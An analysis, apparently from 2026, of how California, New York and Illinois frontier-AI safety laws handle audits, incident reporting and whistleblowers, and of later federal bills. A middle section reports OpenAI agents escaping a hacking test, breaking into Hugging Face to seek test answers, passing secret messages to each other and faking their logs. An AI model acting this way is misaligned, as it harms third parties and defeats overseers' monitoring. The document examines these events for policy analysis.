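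MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* attributes some of the bill's success to a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, apparently OpenAI. OpenAI's position changed less than that phrase suggests, because it wanted a single set of rules in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it hoped to get them from the US federal government or the EU, and by 2026 California and New York had nearly identical laws that other states could copy. OpenAI had also supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability, although Lehane later said that the company had never backed the liability shield itself.

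A company that wants identical state laws has a reason to oppose any new requirement in the third one. Kudon made this argument, saying that the audit violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework". OpenAI endorsed the bill anyway. In its public statement, it praised accountability in general terms but did not explain why it accepted audits. It may have thought they would cost little, or it may have wanted a third matching law enough to accept them.

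Anthropic's position changed less. It had not formally supported SB 1047, but in September 2025 it became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* (2025). By then the audit requirement had been removed from the bill. Anthropic said it was also the first AI company to support Illinois's SB 315, and it helped shape the amendments. After the House vote, its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told the Daily Herald that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" and that he hoped other governments would build on the law.

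Illinois is the first of the three states where Anthropic formally supported a bill with an audit duty. Anthropic's position on such a duty in August 2025 is unknown. It told California that SB 53 would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did. Checking whether companies keep such promises is a modest addition. If Wiener had asked Anthropic to support the 2030 version, it would have had little obvious reason to refuse, but there is no public record that he asked.

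### Could California have done the same?

Critics can cite the Illinois law to argue that requiring audits was always politically possible and that California gave them up unnecessarily. The audit requirement that California dropped was milder than the one Illinois enacted and would have started two years later than Illinois's. Mostly the same trade groups opposed both bills, but they lost in Illinois. The cost of auditing a company against its own promises also doesn't fall much in nine months.

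Supporters can reply that California and New York made the Illinois law possible. Illinois legislators had a tested text to copy. Companies were already writing frameworks and reporting incidents under California's law, so most of SB 315 required little more of them, and the audit was almost the only new provision left to argue about. Latham & Watkins advises developers with compliance programs for the other two states that the Illinois law will require no significant new spending for more than a year.

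OpenAI said it supported state laws because it wanted them to mirror one another, a reason that also depends on there being an earlier law to mirror. If Wiener had insisted on audits and SB 53 had failed, Illinois legislators might have had neither a model nor OpenAI's support.

This is good evidence that SB 53 helped Illinois pass its law, but weaker evidence that SB 53 had to leave out audits to do so. If California had enacted the July 2025 version of SB 53, Illinois could have copied its audit clause with the rest, and OpenAI's preference for matching laws would have worked in favor of audits. So supporters still have to show that keeping the clause would have put SB 53 at serious risk.

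Illinois also shows that a state can require audits without first giving companies time under a disclosure law. Under SB 315, the duties to publish a framework and to have it audited begin on the same day, although the largest developers will by then have followed California's law for two years.

The Illinois law does count against the critics' prediction that a weak law becomes the standard. New York added a regulator and faster incident reports to California's terms, and Illinois added audits to most of New York's. The bargaining model predicts small steps like these once another state's law gives people some protection. But Kudon's objection shows how a standard can hold legislators back. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania told CNHI that the "real question" is whether these laws become a springboard or get locked in as the norm.

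### What was different in Illinois

The table compares the circumstances of California's decision in August 2025 and the Illinois vote in May 2026. The last column gives a judgment of how well each factor explains why only Illinois kept the audit.

| | California, August 2025 | Illinois, May 2026 | As an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 | Pritzker, who promised to sign on the day of the House vote | Plausible but untested |
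| Industry presence | Home of most leading developers | Home of none | Plausible, but New York is a counterexample |
| Support from large developers | None while the bill had an audit | Anthropic and OpenAI | Strong, but tied to the earlier laws |
| Existing compliance | No frontier AI law in force | California's law in force for almost five months | Strong, but tied to company support |
| Available auditors | Few, with audits due in 2030 | More, with audits due in 2028 | Weak |
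| Public concern | High | High | Weak |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not yet announced | Announced in April | Uncertain |
| Federal pressure | The Senate had just rejected a ban on state AI laws | The administration was telling states to wait | Points the other way |

A shortage of auditors was not a good reason for California to drop the audits, because the Assembly committee had already dealt with that problem by delaying them until 2030. Illinois legislators thought about a year and a half was enough time, and by 2030 California could have used auditors who had gained experience elsewhere.

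Public opinion is also a poor explanation. WIRED reports that American voters wanted more AI regulation in 2026, but Wiener said that support for SB 1047 was already close to 80% in 2024. California legislators had popular support for a stronger law and still weakened SB 53. Voters may have cared more by 2026, but the polls cited in this debate mostly measure how many people favor regulation, not how strongly.

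Illinois had more reason to be cautious than California, because Trump had by then signed his order against state AI laws. Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* (2026) reports that Illinois acted despite the administration's warning to stand down. The warning may even have helped the bill. Illinois Democrats presented the law as an answer to federal inaction, and the Daily Herald reported that Pritzker accused Congress and the president at the signing of serving special interests.

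The effect of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to judge. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and CNHI mentions it alongside Wisor's testimony that three leading companies had found their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. News like this gave legislators a reason to act quickly. Didech said in IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that the speed of the technology had left states "no choice but to step in".

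But that is a reason to pass some law, and the law need not have included audits. Didech cited the supply of auditors when he explained why the audit stayed in. California's legislators had also heard serious warnings in July 2025, including the MIT exercise on pandemic pathogens. Mythos may have made legislators more willing to resist the trade groups, or made Anthropic and OpenAI more willing to accept outside checks, but nobody involved in the negotiations has said so publicly.

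New York, like Illinois, is not home to the leading frontier developers, yet the sponsors of its bill dropped audits before the governor was involved. Distance from Silicon Valley was evidently not enough to keep an audit duty in the bill in 2025. It may still have helped in 2026, because Illinois politicians had fewer local jobs and donors to worry about than California's did.

The remaining explanations are hard to separate because each contributed to the next. By May 2026, two earlier laws existed, companies were complying with one of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported a third. Each of these could have made audits easier to enact. Separating them would require a state that tried to enact audits in 2026 without the companies' support, or one that had their support before any such law existed.

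The Illinois law also cannot show whether Newsom or the leaders of California's Appropriations Committee would have blocked SB 53 over audits. Pritzker's willingness to sign an audit law is weak evidence of Newsom's, and Illinois has no known counterpart to the closed-door decision that removed audits from SB 53.

The Illinois law should still shift the burden of proof to those who think California had to drop audits. Before May 2026, they could argue that no American state had enacted an audit duty for frontier AI and that the industry would never tolerate one. Now they need to identify who in California would have stopped a milder version, and explain why that person would have objected to a check that two of the largest developers accepted nine months later.

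SB 315 does not support the critics' case on the other dropped provisions. It has no duty of reasonable care, shutdown duty or release ban, and its negotiators added the clause against private lawsuits in the same revision that made the audit more workable.

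## Are the disclosure laws producing evidence that stronger laws can use?

Supporters of the enacted laws expect disclosure to teach legislators what they need to know before passing stronger rules. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, since January 1, 2026. Legislators learned a lot about frontier AI in that time, but little of it visibly came from the reports the law requires. The most alarming evidence was about AI models that escaped from tests and broke into outside computer systems. California officials decided that the best-known case did not have to be reported, and the public first heard of it from the victim.

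### How disclosure could help legislators

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. Because legislators risk acting too early or too late, SB 53 lets developers design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, which officials can check and legislators can use later. Singer and his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar are not neutral, since Singer helped write the report of Newsom's expert group and Cuéllar was one of the group's leaders.

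The table draws on accounts of the law by CalMatters (2025) and the law firm ZwillGen, and on the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

| Source of evidence | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Everyone | The text, apart from redactions |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
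| Summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers' reports | Attorney general, federal officials or managers | An anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 |

Legislators can see more than the public, but they depend on officials and companies for access. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). CalMatters says anything a company calls a trade secret may be redacted from those reports.

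Published commitments could also influence negligence cases, because American courts treat an industry's usual practice and a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If every large developer promises to test dangerous models in sealed environments, one that doesn't will struggle to argue that the precaution was excessive. But if all the frameworks are vague, a careless developer can argue that it did no less than its competitors.

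### What the published frameworks have shown

SB 53 does not say how specific a framework must be. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that the bill simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Ten months after the law took effect, Singer and colleagues listed the right level of detail among the choices California still had to make. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found commitments so vague that nobody could meaningfully audit them.

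The first prominent allegation that a company had broken the law centered on vague wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

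OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

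The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public record shows that it acted on the allegation. The law helped the Midas Project because a company could now be fined for breaking a published promise. But OpenAI had published its framework voluntarily before the law existed, and outsiders could not determine whether the model was independent enough to need the safeguards. An auditor could have examined OpenAI's tests and reported on how the company reached its decision.

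The dispute is still useful to legislators writing the next law because it suggests that developers should have to define the conditions that trigger their safeguards and resolve any ambiguity before they release a model. Frameworks also let outsiders see when companies lower their standards. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

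### What the state has received

Much less is known about the confidential reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an early guide, said the law suddenly made the Office of Emergency Services an important governing body for frontier AI. The office's reporting page explains how developers and members of the public can submit reports, but gives no figures for how many have arrived or how many staff read them. The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study.

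Legislators do not seem to know much more. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had worked on SB 53, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She leads one of the committees that would have to approve a stronger law, so she should have been among the first to see the evidence if it was reaching legislators as supporters had hoped.

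The summaries of risks from internal use could be the most valuable part of the system, because they could warn officials about a model before its release. But a developer only has to summarize the assessments it has made, and no outsider checks whether those assessments were thorough. The summaries are also secret, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's summaries contained any warning of what happened that summer.

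### Did OpenAI have to report its escaped agents?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and their only permitted internet access was through an internal service that fetched software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers.

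The attack involved hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The definition of a critical safety incident, which AGORA reproduces with the rest of the law, has four parts:

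1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three parts did not apply, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The fourth may have applied. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But that test measured hacking ability, and the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. Agents that faked their logs arguably did deceive OpenAI. It is harder to say whether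 this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law does not specify how to measure that.

An earlier version of SB 53 might have made the hack reportable. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener listed major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model among the incidents companies would have to report, and did not mention injury. The September 2025 amendments limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. A press release is only a rough guide to a bill's text, but the narrower definition made it easier for officials to conclude that the hack was not reportable.

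Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, since the earlier bill also covered incidents that only increased the risk of critical harm. But he wrote both bills and was running for Congress partly on his record on AI, so he had a reason to stress the difference between them.

A broader definition would still not have guaranteed a prompt report. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with weak monitoring can meet the deadline and still report well after the incident began. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. It has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

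### How the public found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI had publicly connected it to its own models. OpenAI then voluntarily described its part, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later publicized other cases. Some incidents came out through the press, such as the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

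*Irreplaceable Education Fund's Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law (2026)* shows how much outsiders depended on journalists. Four advocacy groups sued five developers in November over what they called loss-of-control events. They alleged that agents had tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, accessed an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. Their sources for these three incidents were The New York Times, the BBC and ABC News.

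Officials outside California also had to ask the company directly. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced on August 3 that 15 states were demanding information from OpenAI about the hack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

The most detailed outside account came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that OpenAI had chosen to let in. They published their report in late August, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Calvin praised the report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

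Those questions are among the most important for a legislator deciding whether to require better monitoring. SB 1047 would have required audits of developers' internal controls starting in 2026. No one can know whether an auditor would have spotted the weakness in OpenAI's test before July, but the audits would have made it harder for OpenAI to exclude its own conduct from scrutiny afterward.

### What the attorney general has done

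California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He filed a lawsuit on November 16.

The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. SB 53 sets no standard for how safely a company must run its tests, which may be why he used older, broader laws.

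Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If OpenAI included those policies in its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. The suit is the clearest example so far of a company's promises being used as evidence against it, as supporters of disclosure expected. It is less clear that SB 53 made this possible, because companies can also be sued for misleading statements they made voluntarily.

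According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation.

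No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If that is true, other developers may have had similar incidents that the state doesn't know about, which is a good argument for a wider reporting duty.

### Could whistleblowers have filled the gap?

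Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted most of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025). It argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In 2026, reporters and the attorney general did play those roles. Whistleblowers have been less visible, though any who used the official channel would have done so confidentially.

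SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who handle critical safety risks. Early drafts also covered other employees, contractors, board members and officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An engineer who noticed strange traffic on OpenAI's network in May might not have been covered, and a contractor certainly would not have been.

Sources disagree about what those employees can report. The San Francisco Public Press says the law generally protects them only after someone has died or been injured, with an exception for a predicted catastrophe. ZwillGen describes a looser test, under which an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer is endangering public health or safety or has violated the act. The statute's text is closer to ZwillGen's account, although the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report a danger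 before any harm occurs, but risks being unprotected if it might fall short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Even Wiener, who wrote the law, was unsure whether it protected employees before harm occurred. Asked about this in November 2025, he replied, "I think it would be before or after." An employee with the same doubt may well keep quiet rather than risk their career.

According to Sunny Gandhi of Encode, companies had asked for limits because they worried that protecting a large number of people could expose trade secrets or lead to unfair use of the protections. But federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect contractors as well as employees, and they cover warnings about hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The governor's expert group had also recommended protecting contractors.

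Nobody can yet measure how many warnings the narrower wording has prevented. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a public letter calling for a slowdown, so many insiders are willing to speak in general terms. A legislator would learn more from one engineer's specific account of a failed safeguard, but SB 53 gives no new protection to many of the engineers who could provide one.

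### Is it too early to judge the law?

Defenders of SB 53 can fairly say it has had little time to work, since the first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblowers' reports are not due until 2027. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step and say California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

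Some of the law's problems may shrink with time. Developers may write clearer frameworks after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, especially if the attorney general fines someone for breaking a promise. From 2027, New York's new office can write reporting rules, so it could ask for details that California's law leaves to the companies.

The definition of an incident will remain a problem unless it is amended. If a loss of control has to injure someone before it counts as an incident, the state will still not learn about near misses that could help it prevent injuries. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary security breaches, but hundreds of agents escaping their developer's control and attacking another company is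 close to the kind of danger legislators had in mind.

In this case, the narrow definition did have one useful effect, which was to give the law's critics a concrete amendment to ask for. Because California had a reporting law, legislators could ask an official whether the hack had triggered it, and his answer identified a specific gap. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI itself said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

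That is less than supporters promised. They expected disclosures to change minds, but the hack would have been just as alarming without SB 53, and Hugging Face would still have revealed it. In the bargaining model, such an event can make a governor willing to sign a stronger bill whether or not a weak law is in force. To credit the disclosure law with that change, supporters would need to show that a framework, confidential summary or incident report gave officials important information they would not otherwise have had.

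The first yearly summary from the Office of Emergency Services will be an early chance to do so. If the office counts only incidents that meet the threshold as Snow applied it, the summary could leave out most or all of the times OpenAI lost control of its agents, including the Hugging Face hack.

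## Have later bills regained what was dropped?

Audits are the only dropped provision that a state has since enacted. Liability, shutdown duties and limits on releasing models have reappeared only in federal bills, none of which has become law. Critics who expected these provisions to disappear for good did not foresee those bills, but they may still be right that the provisions won't become law.

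The three federal proposals that go furthest are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of them. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

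| Dropped provision | Enacted since SB 53 | Federal bills and drafts | Voluntary pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028; rules for auditors in California; a study in Virginia | Outside evaluators in FRONTIER and MONITOR; government evaluators in SAFE AI | Six companies to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |
| Liability | None | SAFE AI; Trahan's CLAIM Act draft | None |
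| Shutdown | None | AI Kill Switch Act; a Senate kill-switch bill | None |
| Release ban | None | Power to block or approve models in all three main proposals | Federal reviews of new models |

### Does California now require audits?

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026, a year after legislators removed the audit duty from SB 53. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on both bills.

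Neither law requires developers to be audited, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) also refers to "audit requirements", but describes only a framework and a registry. Registration becomes mandatory on January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

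California has not restored the audit duty dropped from SB 53, but it is now addressing the lack of auditors and standards that led the bill to delay the first audits until 2030. If the duty had stayed, the auditor registry would have been running for a year before those audits began. The registry may still matter for Illinois's audits, because most of the leading developers are in California and their auditors may have to register there.

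Newsom's signature makes it less likely that he objected to outside audits in principle. But it is only weak evidence that he would have accepted a compulsory audit in 2025, because a developer that doesn't want an audit loses nothing under either law, and because he signed after a summer of alarming incidents, which he mentioned in his statement.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature enacted HB 797, which directs a state technology commission to study how to license independent auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027. Licensing auditors would still not require anyone to hire one.

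Meanwhile, the largest companies have promised to hire auditors without a law requiring it. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Hashim and colleagues report that the president's AI task force has given the companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It also reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards are due.

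If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But Illinois can fine a company that fails to get an audit, while a company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the White House. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups warned Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

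### Has any legislature restored liability?

No state has restored liability, and one Illinois bill would instead have shielded developers from it in cases of catastrophic harm. OpenAI supported the bill but later said it had never backed the shield. It may have wanted the other provisions, but legislators could reasonably have counted it as a supporter of the whole bill. The audit law Illinois enacted contains no such shield.

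Proposals in Congress for more liability increased in the fall of 2026. Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On September 30, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Law360). A week later, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

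The SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious clause. Hashim and colleagues write that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under SB 1047, liability would have depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the SAFE AI Act makes developers liable however careful they were, it is stricter than the duty California gave up, at least for harm done by a model acting on its own, such as the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

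The clause may be narrower when a person misuses a model. If a terrorist gets a model's help with a biological weapon, the developer could argue that the model only answered a request and that the terrorist committed the harmful act. SB 1047's duty would have covered a developer's failure to take reasonable care against such misuse.

None of these liability proposals has become law. California had a stronger case for dropping liability than for dropping the other provisions, and legislators have so far made the least progress in restoring it. The critics' forecast has been largely accurate on liability.

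### Who could shut down or block a model?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act. They introduced the bill in Congress on July 23, 2026, within days of the news that OpenAI's models had escaped. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm.

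SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let developers set their own conditions for a shutdown. Lieu and Moran's bill would let the government decide, which makes it stronger on this point. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce a kill-switch bill in the Senate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

The federal government has already stopped models without such a law. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes how the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If the company could comply with that order, a duty to be able to shut down its own models would have added little burden. An escaped agent is a harder case, because the developer may not know where it is running or even that it has escaped.

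The three main proposals also address the decision to release a model, as New York's dropped ban did. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' account.

| | FRONTIER, as revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
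| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet federal standards; Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not enacted | Not enacted | Discussion draft |

All three federal proposals would give the government more direct control than New York's ban, which the attorney general would have had to enforce in court. MONITOR is the clearest case, because a developer could not go ahead if the government simply didn't respond. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which began as voluntary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in the days before June 4, 2026, Trump signed an order setting up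 voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. No version of SB 1047 or the RAISE Act contained this power. Hashim and colleagues say that CAISI could use it to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

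Proposals this strong have stalled before. On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, the Senate referred a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to committee. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would have required the Department of Energy to test the most powerful AI systems and imposed fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

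The House was no quicker, and none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee there in the summer of 2026 had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The proposals show that lawmakers could still raise these duties after California and New York dropped them, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a majority will vote for them.

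### How could Congress override the states?

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which displaces stricter state rules. Companies that ask for a single national standard usually mean a ceiling. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 could discourage state AI laws but not repeal them, and the greater threat to those laws comes from Congress.

In June 2026, Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), states could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, and injured people could still have brought product liability claims. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly regulate developers, so these exceptions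 would not have prevented their preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the original FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that they narrowed preemption to three functions and included yearly independent audits and an emergency power. The audit duty would have applied to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. That test could reach some developers that spend heavily but fall below the states' revenue threshold.

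Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the July bill would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. In return, it would have created a nationwide audit duty and given the federal government a way to stop a dangerous model. This was a serious offer, since no state had a way to stop one. Its main drawback was that states could not have strengthened the rules in those areas if Congress later failed to update them.

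Because developers use one safety framework nationwide, a preemptive federal law has to improve on the strongest state law to leave the public better off. In June 2026, the strongest audit duty was the one Illinois had just passed. A federal law that only matched SB 53 would have weakened protections, even for people in states with no AI law.

By December, none of the three main proposals would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

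But the proposals that would restore the most also give companies the fewest reasons to support them, because without preemption the sponsors have less to offer. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed. His interest was tied to getting preemption, and Hashim and colleagues report that he has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

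### Did the states hand Congress a low ceiling?

Members of Congress borrowed from the state laws. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The June draft also built on the states' definitions but changed several of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, under the draft, an incident would not have had to cause actual harm to be reportable. That would have closed much of the gap that let OpenAI's escaped agents go unreported in California. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid controls, which the state laws cover.

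A common standard can therefore serve as a draft for others to improve. It can also weaken the argument for preemption. The three states' frontier AI laws already shared most of their text when Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, praised the July bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

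The best evidence that later bills can regain only a little of what was dropped is a bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated to members of Congress. Under the draft, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Politico observed that this language mirrors SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

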